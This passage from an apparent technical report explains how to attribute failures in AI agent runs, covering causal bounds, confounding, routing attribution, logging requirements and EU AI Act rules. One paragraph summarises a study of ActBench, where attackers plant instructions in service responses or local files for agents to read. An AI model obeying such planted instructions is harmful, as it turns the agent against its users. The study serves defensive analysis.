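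| This component could not have affected the output | The system diagram includes every channel and every possible call | Two agents edited a shared file that nobody logged |
| This deviation is associated with failure | The logged runs are typical, and the definition of failure doesn't depend on the deviation | Crashes stopped the logger, so the worst runs are missing |
| Test this component first | The list includes the faulty component, and its ranking is better than a random order | The fault was an omitted call, which left nothing to rank |

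### Order, paths and priorities

A fault report can most safely claim what ran, provided that the program recorded it during the run. Routing that an engineer recomputes later with different software doesn't meet this condition.

An engineer cannot rule out a component as the source of a fault from the trace alone. If a detector misses a speed sign, the trace contains no edge from the detector to any classifier, even though the detector is at fault. The engineer should therefore look for paths in a diagram of every connection the system could have used, not just those it did use.

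The diagram also has to include influences that involve no message. An agent that uses up a shared step budget can make another agent stop early. Even other users' requests to the same server can occasionally change a token.

A recommendation about what to test first can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose one of 50 steps is decisive. Testing them in random order takes 25.5 tests on average. If a ranking puts the decisive step among the first five half the time, and otherwise puts it at a random position among the other 45, the average falls to 15.5. A bad ranking wastes time, but it won't lead the investigator to blame the wrong component as long as they keep testing.

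### Associations that come from the data set

The failure score that Chowdhury and D'Souza use measures association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. Even a claim of association needs a suitable comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to read. In 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks they analysed, the instructions arrived in a response from an online service rather than through a local file. But 84.6% of the task pairs they could label (225 of 266) used service responses, so the high share among successful attacks does not show that service responses are more dangerous.

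Adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it targeted, the odds ratio between the two routes was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't establish a difference in either direction. The labelling was also uneven, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify where the agent first encountered the planted text in about 97% of cases for service responses but only 69% for the other group. The 84.9% figure correctly describes these runs, but it is not evidence that service responses mislead agents more easily.

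### The probability of necessity

Suppose that a deviation and a failure occurred in the same run. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the failure would not have occurred without the deviation:

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

Here $x$ means that the deviation occurred and $x'$ that it did not, while $y$ means failure and $y'$ means success. The expression $y'_{x'}$ means that the outcome would have been success without the deviation.

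A log can't supply this number directly, because no run happened both with and without the deviation. But it can limit the possible values if there is no confounding, which means that the runs with the deviation would otherwise have failed as often as the runs without it. In that case,

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(y' \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}\right)$$

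Suppose that 60% of runs with the deviation fail, compared with 20% of runs without it. Of 100 runs with the deviation, 60 fail, and 20 would have failed without it. Even if all 20 are among the 60 that failed, the other 40 failures would not have occurred without the deviation, so the probability of necessity is at least 40/60, or 67%. It could be as high as 100%, because all 20 could instead be among the 40 runs that succeeded.

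If 30% of runs with the deviation fail and 25% of runs without it fail, then anywhere from 17% to 100% of the failures with the deviation may have depended on it. Logging more runs would measure the two failure rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. The upper bound falls below 100% only when the failure rate with the deviation is higher than the success rate without it. With failure rates of 90% and 40%, for example, the range is 56% to 67%.

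Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. Without confounding, a doubled failure rate guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50%. But the test is conservative, because that probability may be above 50% even when the failure rate rises only from 25% to 30%.

If the deviation never prevents a failure, the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. This assumption is reasonable for a corrupted file but less so for many agent actions. An extra search might mislead the agent on one task but prevent a failure on another.

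### Why input difficulty is the usual confounder

Hard tasks tend to produce more searches, retries, low confidence scores and calls to fallback modules, and they also tend to fail more often. Almost any unusual event in a log is therefore likely to be more common in failed runs, whether or not it contributes to failure. In the following hypothetical log, the deviation makes no difference to the failure rate at either level of difficulty.

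| Tasks | Runs with the deviation | Of these, failed | Runs without it | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 70 | 20 | 14 |
| Easy | 20 | 2 | 100 | 10 |
| All | 120 | 72 (60%) | 120 | 24 (20%) |

An engineer who saw only the bottom row would calculate that at least 67% of the 72 failures depended on the deviation, even though possibly none did. If the confounding is unknown, the log alone is consistent with any share from 0% to 100%.

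*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds by using other measured variables. In the example, if difficulty is the only confounder, we can apply the formula to hard and easy tasks separately. At most 30 of the 70 failures on hard tasks, and both failures on easy tasks, could have depended on the deviation. The share of failures that depended on it is therefore between 0 and 32/72, or 44%. The upper bound is above zero because the deviation could have caused some failures and prevented as many others.

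The measure of difficulty must not depend on the deviation. Run length is a poor measure because the deviation may have made the run longer. The agent's success rate on the same task in other runs is better, although it can't reflect difficulties that arose partway through this run.

An experiment on new runs also helps, even if nobody can rerun the old failures. Suppose engineers take a random sample of similar tasks and prevent the deviation. Tian and Pearl show that combining the result with the log gives

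$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(y) - P(y_{x'})}{P(x, y)}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(y'_{x'}) - P(x', y')}{P(x, y)}\right)$$

where $P(y_{x'})$ is the failure rate in the experiment. In the example, 40% of all the logged runs failed. If 40% still fail when the engineers prevent the deviation, the range is 0 to 67%. If the failure rate falls to 20%, the range is 67% to 100%.

Combining the two sources can also reveal a cause that can't be seen in the log alone. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, half of all patients choose to take a drug. Of every 1,000 who take it, 2 die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who don't, so the drug looks protective. But in a randomised trial, 14 of every 1,000 patients die without the drug. Non-users are half the population, so their deaths alone contribute 14 per 1,000 to the overall rate, which matches the trial. So no one who chose the drug would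 have died without it, and the drug caused every death among them. It looked protective because terminally ill patients avoided it.

Engineers usually know at least part of how their system's parts connect, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how this knowledge can tighten the bounds further. However, all these calculations treat the measured rates as exact, so small samples add more uncertainty. Tian and Pearl also note that the probability of necessity is too crude for causes that act through several stages, as many do in an agent's run.

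### What observation can establish by itself

Observation alone can sometimes predict a model's behaviour. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that learned to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The rule was ambiguous, so models could learn to handle unfamiliar inputs in different ways. They found that observational tools could predict this behaviour, and they argued against treating causal intervention as the only basis for explaining a model.

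This was a toy task, but the point is reasonable. If an attention pattern reliably predicts which models will fail on new inputs, a developer can use it to choose a model without knowing whether the pattern causes the failures. The developer would need to know whether it causes the failures before trying to repair a model by changing its attention.

Routing records can also support claims about the router itself. Armstrong (2026), in *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State*, considers routers that keep their weights between requests and adjust them after each result. The choices form a tree, so if a router gives a group of tools a weight of 0.6 and one tool has a weight of 0.7 within that group, the tool's overall share is 0.42. The shares within a group add up to the group's share.

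Armstrong treats these shares as the deployed system's learned preferences, not as measures of what the tools contribute. A weak tool with a large share is then evidence of a problem with the router. The method doesn't apply directly to a typical mixture-of-experts router, which computes new weights for each token.

To compare preference with contribution, Armstrong had five language models choose among five tools on seven benchmarks, and calculated each tool's Shapley value from performance with all 31 possible menus of those tools. Across the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between a tool's share and its Shapley value ranged from −0.80 to +1.00. It averaged +0.22 in the nine combinations where the model's favourite tool was also the best one, and about +0.01 in the other 26.

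On one programming benchmark, GLM-5.1 sent 69% of the problems to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b performed better on the same problems and had the largest Shapley value. The log was enough to identify GLM-5.1's preference for DeepSeek-V3.2, but finding out that gpt-oss-120b would have done better required running it.

Armstrong calculated the shares in this experiment by feeding each log through a learning rule separate from the models, which raises a tool's weight after a success and lowers it after a failure. This may be why DeepSeek-V3.2's share was only 0.36. For a model that stores no routing weights, a simple count of its choices probably describes its preferences more clearly.

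### When to trust a trace-based estimator

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to its history should either intervene in that run or use an estimator that has passed a test on representative cases, with the right answers established by intervention. A company might rerun a few hundred failures to test its estimator, then apply it to thousands of other logs.

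The test failures should come from the same kinds of agent and task as the failures the company wants to explain. A test set of planted errors, for example, would have overstated the performance of the word-based classifier, which did much worse on natural errors. The company should also choose the test cases at random, because testing only those where the estimator is confident would hide what it misses.

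The estimator's probabilities should be well calibrated. If it gives each of 100 steps a 70% chance of being decisive, about 70 of them should be decisive. The company should also report how uncertain the result is. An estimator that is right in 32 of 40 tests has a measured accuracy of 80%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%.

A successful test supports claims only about the effect it measured. An estimator that predicts which corrections repair a run may be poor at predicting what happens when the agent redraws its own action. The company should also repeat the test when the underlying model changes. The estimator gives only a probability for a new case, so an important case may still justify a rerun.

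Few published studies include the interventions this would require. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used two language-model coders to classify 41 papers about agent failures. One coder found a single paper in which researchers restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

### How to word a finding

An investigator can usually replace a causal claim with a description of the evidence without losing the report's useful content. The following examples are hypothetical.

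| Overstated | Defensible |
|---|---|
| The speed-sign classifier caused the failure. | The detector reported no sign, so the classifier did not run. We have not tested whether the classifier could have read the sign. |
| Expert 17 was responsible for 60% of the wrong answer. | The router gave expert 17 a weight of 0.6 at this token. We have not rerun the model without it, so we do not know its effect. |
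| Outdated search results caused two thirds of the failures. | Runs with outdated results failed 60% of the time, and other runs failed 20% of the time. We have not checked whether outdated results are more common on hard tasks. We recommend testing this step first. |

A fault report can make a stronger claim after an intervention, such as: "We restored the run to step 12 and replaced the outdated result with a current one. The agent then succeeded in 14 of 20 continuations, compared with 3 of 20 when we supplied the outdated result again." The report should include a replay certificate as evidence that the restored state matched the original.

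### What to log for later interventions

Mahale lists twelve requirements for being able to attribute an agent's decision later. They fall into three levels, each building on the one before.

| Purpose | What to record or arrange |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the run | An ID for the run, the order of the steps and where each got its input; the type of each step; all inputs and outputs; the exact rule that determines the outcome |
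| Rerun it with one change | The key used for each random draw; the probabilities the model sampled from; the model, software and hardware versions; whether each tool is safe to run again; the outside data each tool read, and when |
| Defend the attribution | Logs kept for as long as the technical documentation; a way to join logs held by different companies; effects reported with their signs, and how often a calculated ratio was undefined |

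The rule that determines the outcome should not use a language model, because variation in the model's judgements would affect every estimate. Tools need safety labels so that a replay doesn't, for example, issue a second refund. If the replay skips an unsafe tool, it should record that.

Mahale recommends generating each random draw from a key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition number. An edit to an earlier message then can't change which random numbers later steps receive. If the environment's own random events used such keys, a snapshot would no longer need to save a position in a random stream, the detail that was missing in AgentCE-Bench. Engineers can easily include these keys at the design stage, but can't add them to a run that has already happened.

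Storing the model's probabilities is the most expensive requirement. Without them, attribution is still possible, but estimates of how a step affected later decisions are less precise. Mahale derived the list from what the estimators need, and no company has yet tried to follow it. The list covers only an agent's steps. To study a failure inside the model, an engineer would need the weights and the original tokens, and for a mixture-of-experts model, a record of which experts the router selected.

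### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't specify which steps or tool calls a credit-scoring system must log.

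The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

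Providers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024). Mahale notes that they must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a system's documentation may still be available years after its logs are deleted.

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could probably comply by explaining how much the credit score counted and why it refused the loan, without knowing which retrieval or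 tool call led to the score.

This right falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*), and Mahale treats it as already in force. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a lender might argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

Mahale also thinks the duty to investigate serious incidents is in force. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so it would be sensible to run any interventions on a copy. The Act doesn't specify what records the investigation should use. More detail may come from a European standard on AI logging, whose draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, or from the Commission's template for monitoring plans, which is due by 2 September 2027.
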